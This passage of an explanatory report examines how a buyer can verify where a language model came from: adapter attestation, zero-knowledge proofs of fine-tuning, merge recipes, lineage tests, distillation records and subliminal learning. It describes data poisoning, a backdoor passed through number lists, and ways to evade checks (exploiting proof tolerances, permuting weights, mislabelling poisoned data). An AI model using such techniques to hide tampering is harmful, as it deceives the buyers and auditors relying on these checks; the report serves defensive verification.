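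vLLM also gives each adapter an ID number, but in the developers' sample extension the number comes from the adapter's name. The extension uses Python's built-in hash function, which isn't cryptographic and by default gives a different result for the same name each time the program restarts. As for the logs, vLLM's *Using LoRA adapters*, the documentation for an older release, mentions a warning that appears when run-time loading is on. That would alert the agency that adapters could change, but not that one had. The current documentation on adapters describes no attestation of any kind.

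NVIDIA's Dynamo serving software can also load and unload adapters without a restart, from a local folder, cloud storage or Hugging Face. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* tells operators to keep the loading interface on a trusted administrative network. This sensible precaution protects the agency only from people outside that network.

Running the server inside a TEE doesn't solve the problem alone. If the program hashes Heron at startup and loads an adapter an hour later, the signed statement is still genuine but no longer describes the model. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, is one of the most thoroughly attested AI services. Apple extended it to Google's data centres in June 2026. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple will allow outside inspection of everything from the firmware to the application code, but it mentions neither weights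 nor adapters. Apple said its security guide would give more technical detail.

The agency can close most of this gap with ordinary software. The easiest way is to leave run-time loading off, hash every adapter at startup and refuse any that isn't on a signed list. If the agency needs to load adapters after startup, the loading code should do the same check, and each signed answer should include the identifier of the combination that produced it. Hashing a 550-megabyte adapter takes about a second, far less time than hashing Heron.

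### Proving how someone trained an adapter

A signed list shows that the agency approved a particular adapter, but not how Millbrook made it. Millbrook could train the adapter inside a TEE, but the agency would then have to trust the hardware maker. A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need for that trust. Millbrook runs a computation on private inputs and produces a file that anyone can use to check the result without seeing the inputs.

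LoRA makes such proofs easier because only A and B change, so Millbrook has to prove updates to far fewer weights. Millbrook still has to prove the calculations through the frozen base, since these determine how A and B should change.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also known as VeriLoRA, proves every part of a training step. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next words and the software measures the error. The backward pass works out how to change A and B to reduce that error, and the update applies the change. The prover first commits to the base weights, the adapter, the training example and the intermediate results. The commitment hides these numbers and prevents the prover from changing them later.

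The verifier checks a matrix multiplication by testing the claimed result at a random point instead of repeating the work. The point comes from a set of about 2²⁵⁴ numbers, so a wrong result has a negligible chance of passing. For functions that aren't simple additions and multiplications, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, the prover shows that each input and output appear together in a public table of correct pairs. Each table has 65,536 entries, so the software splits a softmax input into five pieces that each fit in a table.

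Liao and colleagues tested the system on six models with 3 to 13 billion weights, using a single GPU and adapting only one matrix in each layer. Their times are for one training step on one example, and they don't combine the proofs from different steps. For the slowest model, OPT-13B, proving took 249 seconds and making the commitments took another 554. At that rate, one pass through the agency's 5,000 reports would take about 46 days for a model less than a fifth of Heron's size, and the agency would need about five hours to check the proofs.

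Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, designed a system that also covers the choice of data. Applied to Millbrook's adapter, it would work like this:

1. Millbrook publishes a hash of Heron, a Merkle root of the training data and a hash of the recipe, which sets the rank, the learning rate, the way of choosing examples and the other settings. It can lodge all three with a notary.
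2. For each training step, Millbrook proves that the examples came from the committed data and that the calculation followed the recipe.
3. Each step's proof includes the hash of the weights before and after the step, so Millbrook can't skip or reorder steps.
4. The software combines the step proofs into a single proof for the whole run.
5. The agency checks that proof against the three published values and the hash of the finished weights.

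Millbrook can choose the examples with a public random seed, so the agency can work out which ones it used at each step. It can instead keep the choice secret and prove only that the examples belong to the committed data, which added about 6% to the proving time. The recipe can also limit how often certain kinds of example appear. One test capped medical examples at 5%, and an auditor could confirm the cap without reading any of them. When Akgül and colleagues deliberately changed the learning rate partway through a run, the proof failed.

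| | Liao and colleagues | Akgül and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | Base weights, adapter, example and intermediate results | Base model, dataset and recipe, all before training |
| Proved | Forward pass, backward pass and update | The same, plus the choice of examples and the recipe |
| Size of base model | 3 to 13 billion weights | Not given |
| Work in one step | One example | 64 examples of up to 2,048 tokens, by default |
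| Proving time per step | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 for commitments | 17 seconds at rank 8, 31 at rank 16 |
| Checking time | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds per step | 0.18 seconds for the whole run |
| Data to check | 136 to 233 megabytes of commitments per step | 4.1 megabytes for the whole run |

The proving times are hard to reconcile. Akgül and colleagues' system appears to be about a thousand times faster per example than the best result from Liao and colleagues. Akgül and colleagues used up to four GPUs instead of one, but that explains only a small part of the difference. They may have used a much smaller base model, but they don't name it or give its size. They also say a full pass through the data takes 10,000 steps, although their larger dataset of 200,000 examples makes only 3,125 batches of 64. The slower times are a safer guide for a model like Heron.

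Their proofs also require changes to training, because they use fixed-point numbers and an approximate softmax. The adapted models did slightly worse as a result, with perplexity about 2% to 3% higher than after ordinary training.

### Connecting the proof to Heron

The hash of Heron in Millbrook's proof won't match the one in Northlake's manifest. Northlake used SHA-256, which takes a lot of computation inside a proof, so Akgül and colleagues use hash functions designed for proofs, such as Poseidon. If Heron's weights are public, the agency can compute both hashes from the same files. If Northlake keeps the weights secret, it has to sign the second hash as well. Liao and colleagues' system has the same problem, because it hides the base weights behind a commitment that only someone with the weights can connect to Heron.

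The proof also doesn't show that the server loaded the finished adapter, used the right scaling factor or added it to the right version of Heron. If Millbrook proved its training on the full-precision weights and the agency runs the 4-bit file, the weight in the earlier example is 0.35 instead of the 0.36 that Millbrook trained.

A subtler weakness is the amount of error the proof permits. As Akgül and colleagues write the rule, each new weight passes if it is within a set tolerance of the correct value, and that tolerance includes the permitted error in softmax, 0.003 by default. AdamW, the training method they use, usually moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. For adapters, that rate is often around 0.0002, well below the tolerance. If the software applies the rule as written, a dishonest trainer could move every weight in a direction of its choosing and still pass.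 Akgül and colleagues argue that such tricks fail because the proof enforces the limits at every step, but small errors within those limits can add up over thousands of steps.

### Are the committed data harmless?

Like Northlake's Merkle root, even a perfect proof doesn't show that the committed data are trustworthy. If 300 of the 5,000 training examples are invented reports that always favor one foreign supplier, the adapter learns from them exactly as the recipe prescribes, and the proof is still valid.

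Caps on each kind of training example don't help much, because whoever prepares the data also labels it. Millbrook could label the invented reports as general writing and stay well under every cap. It could also train twenty adapters on slightly different datasets, each with a valid proof, and release the one that best served its purpose.

The privacy of these proofs is a drawback here because the agency can't read the training examples, so someone else outside Millbrook has to. An auditor could read them under a confidentiality agreement and recompute the Merkle root to confirm that they are the committed dataset. A house-style adapter is easier to check because the agency wrote the 5,000 reports itself. It can build the Merkle tree before handing them over and accept only a proof with that root. If the proof is sound, Millbrook can't have added any examples of its own.

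## Merged models with several parents

An adapter has one base model, but a merged model has at least two parents, often from different publishers, and the agency has to account for all of them. Monarch-7B is a useful example because its recipe is public. The developer mlabonne made it from three other models with mergekit, a free tool. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) reports that people have used mergekit to merge thousands of models.

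### The arithmetic of merging

The simplest merge is a weighted average. Suppose Millbrook fine-tunes Heron on legal documents and averages the result with the original, using coefficients of 0.6 for Heron and 0.4 for the legal version. If a weight is 0.31 in Heron and 0.28 in the legal version, the merged weight is

0.6 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.298

The software does the same for all 70 billion weights. This works only if the models have the same shape. They nearly always descend from the same base too, because averaging unrelated models usually produces a model that outputs nonsense.

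Another method adds up each model's differences from a common base. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) gives the formula as

merged = base + λ × (sum of the differences from the base)

where λ sets the strength of the changes. Suppose someone else has fine-tuned Heron on computer code, and the same weight is 0.36 in that version. The differences from Heron are −0.03 for the legal version and 0.05 for the coding version. With λ = 1, the merged weight is 0.31 − 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.33, which keeps both changes at full strength. With λ = 0.5, it is 0.32, the plain average of the two fine-tuned versions.

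mlabonne used a more complicated method, dare_ties, with Mistral-7B-v0.1 as the base. For each parent, the software removes a random share of the differences and scales up the rest to compensate. It then multiplies the remaining differences by the parents' coefficients. Where the results for a weight have opposite signs, it keeps only those on the side with the larger total and adds them to the base. The recipe on Hugging Face gives these settings:

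| Input | Coefficient | Differences kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | common base | |
| OmniTruthyBeagle-7B-v0 | 0.36 | 65% |
| NeuBeagle-7B | 0.34 | 60% |
| NeuralOmniBeagle-7B | 0.30 | 60% |

### One undocumented parent is enough

Suppose Millbrook merges its legal version of Heron with the coding version, which an anonymous user posted online. The agency can trace the legal version through Millbrook's records to Heron and Northlake's training run, but it has only a name for the coding version. Nearly every weight in the merged file is a sum that includes a number from the coding version, so the agency can't separate out a documented part to trust and has to treat the whole model as undocumented.

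One of Monarch's parents, NeuBeagle, is itself a merge, so a verifier also has to look up its parents, using the recipe file on Hugging Face's *NeuBeagle-7B* page. Another parent's page, *OmniTruthyBeagle-7B-v0*, lists weights, a tokenizer and a model card but no recipe file, so any account of how mlabonne made that model would have to be in the card.

A merged model's parents can also share an ancestor. The *NeuralPipe-7B* page on Hugging Face describes a merge of mistral-ft-optimized-1218 and NeuralHermes, a fine-tuned version of OpenHermes-2.5. A version of the mistral-ft-optimized-1218 model card proposed by another user (OpenPipe, 2023) gives the recipe for that model, which has two parents. Judging by its name, one of them is a merge that includes OpenHermes-2.5. A flaw in OpenHermes-2.5 could therefore have reached NeuralPipe by two routes. A family tree in which each model has one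 parent can't represent this, so the records need to form a graph that links each model to every model that went into it.

### Why a merge should be easier to rebuild than a training run

Repeating a merge requires only the parents and the recipe, while repeating Heron's training would require the data, the order in which Northlake used it and an enormous amount of computing power. Monarch's recipe file on Hugging Face is 493 bytes. Its four inputs total about 58 gigabytes, and an ordinary computer can combine them in one pass through the weights.

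Developers often choose the coefficients by trying many combinations and testing each result, which can take far longer than the final merge. The verifier can ignore this search, because a rebuild with published coefficients of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 is the same whether mlabonne guessed them or tested a thousand alternatives.

But the recipe has to identify the parents exactly, and Monarch's recipe gives only their names. The parents' owners could upload new weights under the same names. Adding hashes would be easy, since Hugging Face already displays a SHA-256 hash for each large weight file, as on its *NeuralPipe-7B-slerp* page.

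Several other details can change the result:

- **Number format.** Monarch's recipe specifies bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores fewer digits than the standard one in exchange for a wider range. The merged weight of 0.298 becomes about 0.2988 in bfloat16 and 0.2981 in the standard format.
- **Software version.** The recipe doesn't include the version of mergekit. It does include a random seed, which should determine the differences that the software removes. But PyTorch, the library that mergekit uses for its calculations, can produce different random numbers from the same seed in different releases, or on a CPU and a GPU.
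- **Tokenizer and configuration.** *LLMTailor* (2026) notes that mergekit doesn't merge or edit configuration files. The recipe should therefore name the parent that supplies the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template. Monarch's doesn't.
- **File layout.** OmniTruthyBeagle's weights are in three files, and one user's upload of NeuralPipe is in eight. The same weights split in different ways would have different file hashes, so a verifier should compare tensors instead.

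Liu and Tsai rebuilt published GGUF files bit for bit, but nobody seems to have done the same for merged models. The closest evidence comes from researchers who reran their own merges. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) describes its merges as exactly reproducible because the arithmetic gives the same result every time on a CPU, but the researchers didn't save the merged models, so there are no published files for anyone else to match.

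*Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) reports that repeating a merge of image-recognition models produced a result that differed from the archived file by about 3 parts in a million. The method breaks matrices into simpler components before combining them, which creates more opportunities for rounding errors than averaging does. If errors of that relative size were spread evenly over a 7-billion-weight model saved in bfloat16, they would change the rounding of roughly one weight in 2,000, or more than 3 million weights.

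A better test may already exist. OpenPipe noted on its model card that another user, Weyaxi, had apparently published the same merge earlier as Seraph-7B, with the same parents and mergekit defaults. If both uploads are still available, anyone can compare them tensor by tensor. A match would be good evidence that at least some ordinary merges are reproducible across users.

### Hugging Face's parent field

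To find a model's parents, most people will start with the "base_model" entry on its Hugging Face page. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, this entry contains one model's name or, for a merge, a list of names. The site infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized version, though the uploader can set this by hand. It also uses the entry to link the models' pages.

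The uploader usually fills in the field, sometimes automatically through software. Other people also suggest corrections. In *Add base model metadata to model card*, thesunday asked the owner of one of NeuralPipe's grandparents to add that model's parents so that people could trace the genealogy of merged models, and the owner accepted. Hugging Face staff and a bot have proposed similar additions elsewhere.

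The field has no place for merge coefficients. It lists models by name instead of by hash, so unlike the ancestor entry in a bill of materials, it doesn't identify exact versions. It can also leave out an input. For example, Monarch's entry lists its three parents but not Mistral-7B-v0.1, which is needed to repeat the merge.

Estimates of how often the information is missing vary with what researchers count. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* found a parent's name for 93.46% of the models in its dataset, but only by combining the cards' metadata with configuration files, and the researchers still had to check the names for accuracy.

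A third study, *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), examined the text of the cards in 2,055 cases, nearly all of them fine-tuned models, from a dataset whose creators had removed the parent field. A program that collected every model name mentioned in the card found the correct parent in 54.3% of cases. Without the parent field, nearly half of the cards would therefore not have helped a reader identify the parent.

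There is less evidence on how often the entries are wrong, but errors do occur with popular models. OpenPipe's *mistral ft optimized 1227* card describes a merge of four models, while the family tree on the same page lists it as a fine-tune. According to the page, 19 further merges were made from it, and anyone who traced one of them through the field alone would get the wrong history for this ancestor.

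### Testing for a parent in the weights

If there is no record, the agency can look for statistical signs of descent. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a child still resembles its parent weight by weight. Two models trained separately don't resemble each other in this way, even if they have the same shape and give similar answers.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, tests for this without downloading the whole model. It samples 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large matrix and chooses their positions from the matrix's role and layer, so any two models of the same shape are sampled in the same places. It then computes the cosine similarity of the samples, which is 1 if one sample is a positive multiple of the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A 4-bit GGUF version of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model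 of the same shape.

The tool also compares how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, the small lists of numbers that rescale each layer's values, and the singular values of some matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. A formula combines the four comparisons into a probability. At 0.90 or above, the tool names a parent. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports that the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

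Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose developers had documented their parents, with eight candidates to choose from. It picked the right parent every time, with a lowest probability of 0.94, and none of 107 pairs of unrelated models scored above 0.66. These samples are small enough that the true false-alarm rate could be almost 3%, and the tool could miss about a fifth of real descendants. They excluded two hard cases from the score. The tool failed to connect SOLAR-10.7B with its parent, a 32-layer model that SOLAR's makers had expanded to 48 layers, and it returned no verdict on a GPTQ version of a model.

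### Working out the recipe from the merged model

The same samples can reveal a merge's coefficients. If the parents' weights are 0.31 and 0.28 and the merged weight is 0.298, the coefficient *a* of the first parent has to satisfy

0.31*a* + 0.28(1 − *a*) = 0.298

which gives *a* = 0.6. The tool fits the coefficients to about 500,000 sampled weights at once, so random differences in individual weights largely cancel out. For Monarch, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, against published values of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It did well on NeuralPipe too, where the mixture changes from layer to layer.

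The tool still wouldn't certify Monarch as a merge. Two of the three parents differ from Mistral in almost the same way, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed, and the random removal of differences adds noise.

The fit also depends on the user supplying the right candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B is a descendant of Monarch. With Monarch on the candidate list, the tool gave it a coefficient of 1. When the list had only earlier ancestors, the tool gave one of them 0.44, which matches no step in any recipe. So the method is better for checking a declared recipe than for discovering an unknown one. If Millbrook's merge doesn't rebuild exactly, the agency could use the fit to check that the coefficients are roughly as stated. The fit would probably miss a small extra ingredient, since the error for Monarch was as large as 0.011.

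A determined person can defeat weight comparison. Swapping two rows of one matrix and making the matching swap in the next moves the weights without changing the model's answers. Doing this throughout the model would ruin most of modelDNA's comparisons, though it would leave the singular values unchanged. Extensive retraining can erase the resemblance between weights altogether, and a distilled model may have none to begin with.

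### Testing for a parent in the answers

The agency can't sample the weights of a model that it reaches only through a web service. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test that needs only answers. It would work like this for a model suspected of descending from Heron:

1. The tester writes 3,000 unfinished sentences that could continue in many ways, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".
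2. The tester gives each sentence to the suspect, to Heron and to a set of control models that can't be the suspect's ancestors, and records the next word or word fragment from each.
3. The tester counts how often the suspect agrees with Heron and how often it agrees with each control.
4. A statistical test checks whether the agreement with Heron is higher than the agreement with every control by more than chance would explain.

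For example, the suspect might agree with Heron on 50% of the sentences and with the closest control on 35%. With 3,000 sentences, the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so chance could hardly explain a 15-point gap. The test also adjusts for the number of controls to keep the overall risk of a false alarm due to sampling error at 5%.

Nikolić and colleagues ran the test on two collections of models from Hugging Face. One had 10 possible parents and 100 descendants, each with 1 to 4 billion weights. The other had 57 possible parents and 383 known parent-child pairs, and its models had under 1 billion weights. In most of the experiments, the tester had to find the parent among many candidates. In the table, precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of real descendants that the test traced.

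| Sentences | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more sentences helped the test find more descendants but also made it wrong more often. The 5% limit covers only chance in which sentences the tester picked, not real similarity between separately trained models, and a larger sample picks up weaker similarities. Two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, neither derived from the other, gave the same next word for 64% of sentences, compared with an average of 33% for pairs in the smaller collection. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision on the smaller models fell below 10%.

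The test works poorly on merged models. It identifies at most one parent, and only if that parent agrees with the suspect significantly more than every other candidate. An equal mixture of two fine-tuned versions of Heron might agree with both about equally, so the test would identify neither. If one agreed significantly more, the test would identify only that one, and the agency wouldn't learn about the other.

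Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that whoever made the suspect model wasn't trying to hide its origin. Someone trying to hide it could fine-tune the model heavily or add random variation to its answers.

### Why likely descent is weaker than a hash match

A matching hash shows that a file is identical to the signed version, whereas a statistical test shows only that two models are more alike than unrelated models usually are, and people can dispute what that means. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that in July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models in how the spread of their weights varied from layer to layer. Unrelated models typically scored 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and the group's analysis was later taken offline.

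Resemblance also doesn't show which of two models came first or how they are related. Two fine-tuned versions of Heron would resemble each other even though neither came from the other. modelDNA sometimes can't distinguish descendants of Mistral-7B version 0.1 from descendants of version 0.3, because the two versions are so closely related.

For a government buyer, the main weakness is that a test can correctly identify a model's parent without revealing that the model has been tampered with. If someone fine-tuned Heron to favour a foreign supplier, the new model would still be a descendant of Heron, and a perfect test would report it as one. A very high similarity score doesn't rule out such a change. Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, but its weights had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with the original, and modelDNA classified it as a quantized copy.

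## Distilled models whose weights come from elsewhere

A merged model inherits weights from all its parents, but a distilled model (the student) gets only training data from the model it imitates (the teacher).

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released six well-known distilled models alongside its reasoning model R1. Researchers still use them. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports experiments on five of the six.

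### The six students of DeepSeek-R1

R1 has 671 billion weights, far too many for most users to run. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper, reports that the company made the smaller versions by further training open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. The table gives each smaller model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3%.

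| Starting model | Weights | Student's AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 70.0% |

All six models learned from the same 804,745 samples, most of them a single question with a worked answer. About half were mathematics problems and a quarter were programming tasks. The average sample had about 5,400 tokens (words or pieces of words), for a total of 4.3 billion.

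The source of the samples is less clear. One appendix says they were generated with R1. A more detailed appendix attributes about 600,000 of them to an earlier checkpoint, from after the first of two rounds of reinforcement learning. The remaining 200,000 or so came partly from the training data of an older model, DeepSeek-V3, which also generated the reasoning for some of them. DeepSeek collected several answers to each reasoning question and kept only those that were correct and readable.

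The label "distilled from R1" therefore covers at least two teacher models and a filter. This hardly matters for algebra help, but a buyer who relied on a safety audit of the finished R1 would have an audit of the wrong checkpoint.

### What each parent contributes

The student that began as Llama-3.1-8B got all 8 billion of its starting weights from Meta. Its teachers supplied only text, and their weights aren't used in the training calculation. Suppose one sample contains "12 × 12 = 144", and the student gives 144 a 30% chance of coming next. The training software computes an error of −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, and changes each of the student's weights slightly to make 144 more likely. If the chance rises to 40%, the error falls to 0.92.

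The whole process has two steps:

D = F(G(T, P))

S = Train(W₀, D, R)

Here G(T, P) is the text that teacher T generates in response to the questions P, and F is the filter that reduces this text to the training set D. The student S depends on its starting weights W₀, the training set and the recipe R. The teacher affects the student only through D, so two teachers that generated the same text would give the same student if W₀ and R were also the same. DeepSeek trained six different students on one set of text.

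Averaging or rounding R1's weights cannot produce a student's weights. Comparing weights would probably link this student to Llama and show no sign of R1.

### Four records for a distilled model

Suppose the agency wants a model for its staff's laptops. Millbrook puts 800,000 questions to Heron and trains Llama-3.1-8B on the answers. To trace the result back to both parents, the agency would need four records:

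1. **Starting weights.** Millbrook records the hash of the Llama files, which the agency can compare with a manifest signed by their publisher.
2. **Training text.** Millbrook builds a Merkle tree over the questions and answers and signs the root before training starts.
3. **Teacher.** A trusted execution environment signs a statement that a model with Heron's hash wrote these answers to these questions.
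4. **Training run.** Another signed statement shows that a particular program took those weights and that text and produced a file with the student's hash.

The agency then checks that the hashes agree from one record to the next. The filter also needs checking, because the teacher's statement covers everything Heron wrote, while the Merkle tree covers only what Millbrook kept. Millbrook can run the filter inside the protected hardware too, or keep the rejected answers so that an auditor can rerun the filter.

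| Record | What exists today |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | The OpenSSF signing format, though most publishers don't use it |
| Training text | Merkle roots, which are easy to compute, and a record type in Sharif's draft |
| Teacher | Prototypes such as the Cambridge enclave, which signs the model's hash with each question and reply |
| Training run | Intel's Atlas design, which protects only the work on the CPU, and zero-knowledge proofs that are still too slow for large models |

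Nobody seems to have combined the four for a distilled model. C2PA credentials might be able to record the result, since the student's credential could list Llama and the training text as ingredients, and the text's own credential could list Heron.

The teacher's record need not cost much. One statement can cover the whole job, so the hardware has to hash Heron only once. DeepSeek used about 5,000 GPU-hours to create its training sets, which comes to $10,000 at the $2 an hour it assumed. If confidential mode slowed the GPUs by 40%, the largest slowdown Asad and Grunseid measured, the job would cost less than $7,000 extra.

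### Why a training run is hard to repeat

Training is much harder to repeat exactly than quantization, so the agency may not be able to check the model by repeating the training and comparing hashes, the way it can check a quantized file. Millbrook's recorded text would help by saving the agency from having to reproduce Heron's answers, which involve random choices.

When llama.cpp quantizes a model, a rounding difference in one block of weights stays in that block. In training, however, each step starts from the weights the previous step left, so a difference in the first step affects all the later ones. DeepSeek processed 64 samples at a time, so one pass through its data took about 12,600 steps.

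Such differences arise easily on GPUs, where the order of addition can vary. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Developers can often force a fixed order, though this usually slows the computation, but the agency would also need the same software and probably the same kind of GPU.

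It would also need the complete training recipe. DeepSeek gives each student's starting learning rate, the batch size and the maximum sample length, but it gives the training length only as "2–3 epochs" (passes through the data), so the number of steps is uncertain by about 12,600. The order of the samples matters too.

If Millbrook saved the weights every 1,000 steps, the agency could check part of the training by repeating a few stretches chosen at random. But if its results differed slightly from Millbrook's, it would have to set a tolerance, which a dishonest trainer could exploit, as in the proofs of adapter training. Attested hardware is the more practical choice for training.

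### Learning a trait from unrelated text

Even with all four records in order, the text may carry more than a reader can see in it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the basic experiment:

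1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for example with an instruction that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes any reply that isn't a list of numbers in the right format.
4. A student that starts from the same weights as the teacher trains on the lists.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal and compare its answers with those of a control, which trained on lists from a teacher without the trait.

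The student named the teacher's animal more often than the control did. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with computer code and written reasoning instead of numbers, and with misaligned behaviour as well as animal preferences. The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing ancestry, and failed, for example, when the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

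In their reproduction, van der Weijden and colleagues collected 30,000 lists from each teacher and trained each student on 10,000 of them. The largest effects involved politicians. One Qwen student gave Donald Trump as its answer about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control.

Other results were much weaker. Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any trait. Chess moves carried traits less well than numbers did, and Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on lists from teachers that favored those animals. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls the effect brittle, and all its experiments used a teacher and student that started from the same checkpoint.

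### A backdoor in lists of numbers

A fondness for owls is far simpler than a secret loyalty, which might appear only in certain situations. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a behavior that also depends on the situation. They trained a teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. They then had the teacher write lists of numbers and trained students with the same starting weights on about 90,000 of the lists.

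The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others. With names absent from the teacher's training data, the figure was 20.2%. The three students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, far below the teacher's 95.5%.

The researchers made the backdoor easier to pass on by keeping only the half of the lists that were most characteristic of the teacher, and by training the students on the teacher's probabilities for each next token as well as its actual choices. When they trained on the finished lists alone, they needed 4.5 million of them, and the student's rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. If Millbrook trains on probabilities, its Merkle tree has to include them, because a tree of the text alone would leave out most of what the student learned from.

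Ordinary prose can also transfer an ability from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, stayed at about 9.5%, although it could learn to count letters when trained on the task directly.

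They did not test secret loyalties, which are harder to measure. They say their results show only that complex traits can pass between models, not how often this happens in commercial distillation.

### Why the starting weights matter

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation based on steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that software adds to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. On this account, the instruction to love owls pushes the teacher in some direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training on those numbers pushes the student the same way. The direction depends partly on the particular model, so it has less effect on an unrelated one.

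Some evidence supports this. Steering did not make the model favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and those preferences did not transfer to students either. But one vector can't account for everything. The best one Dubiński and colleagues found raised letter-counting accuracy to 48.8%, 11 points below their best student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA training instead. Van der Weijden and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues trained all their students with LoRA, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to a developer who retrains every weight.

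Whatever the cause of subliminal learning, DeepSeek's six students look fairly safe from it, because they started as Qwen or Llama models and their teachers descended from DeepSeek's own base model. But DeepSeek also used the same kind of samples to train R1 itself, and R1 started from the same base model as the teacher checkpoint, which is the setting in which subliminal learning works. Nothing suggests that R1 picked up a bad trait this way, but anyone tracing a flaw in it would want to examine the teacher checkpoint too.

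The hash of the starting weights therefore also helps the agency judge the risk from hidden signals in the text. If the agency compares the ancestries of Heron and the student and finds no common ancestor, these signals are unlikely to have much effect, but if the two share a base model, reading the text is a poor safeguard against them.

### Can filtering the text remove a trait?

If Heron openly favoured a foreign supplier in its answers, Millbrook could filter out those answers by searching for the supplier's name. This is worth doing whatever weights the student starts from, because any model can learn from an explicit recommendation.

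A teacher model can pass a preference to its student through text that never mentions the subject, so searching the training data for that subject won't reveal the transfer. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers with a favourite animal paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals, and a filter kept only the faithful paraphrases. Training on these still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1. The effect for owls was too small to distinguish from chance.

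Statistical filters have had mixed results. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple program to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from a neutral teacher's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) reports a better method, which uses the probabilities that a base model assigns to the lists. Given 30 lists at a time, it scored 0.96 at telling owl-loving teachers from train-loving ones, but only 0.70 at telling owl-loving teachers from teachers with no special instruction. An inspector who doesn't know what to look for faces a task closer to the second one, and would presumably do worse.

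The filter can even introduce a trait. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher. They generated random numbers, estimated how each one would affect a model's favourite animal, and had the training software ignore some of them, which changed the model's stated favourite. The result is preliminary, and the useful numbers differed between models and even between training runs with different random seeds. But Millbrook could do this in its training program without changing the Merkle root of the text. The attested record therefore has to cover the training code and any samples or tokens that it skips.

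The teacher's record should also cover its full deployed configuration, including any instructions, adapters and steering vectors. Cloud and colleagues' teacher had ordinary weights and got its preference for owls from an instruction. If Millbrook put such an instruction before every question, a statement containing Heron's hash would still be true, but the hash would not reflect the instruction.

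Searching the text is less useful than knowing which teacher wrote it, how that teacher was set up, and what auditors found when they tested it. If Heron is trustworthy and the record is complete, there may be no hidden trait to filter out.

### The dispute over Chinese companies' students

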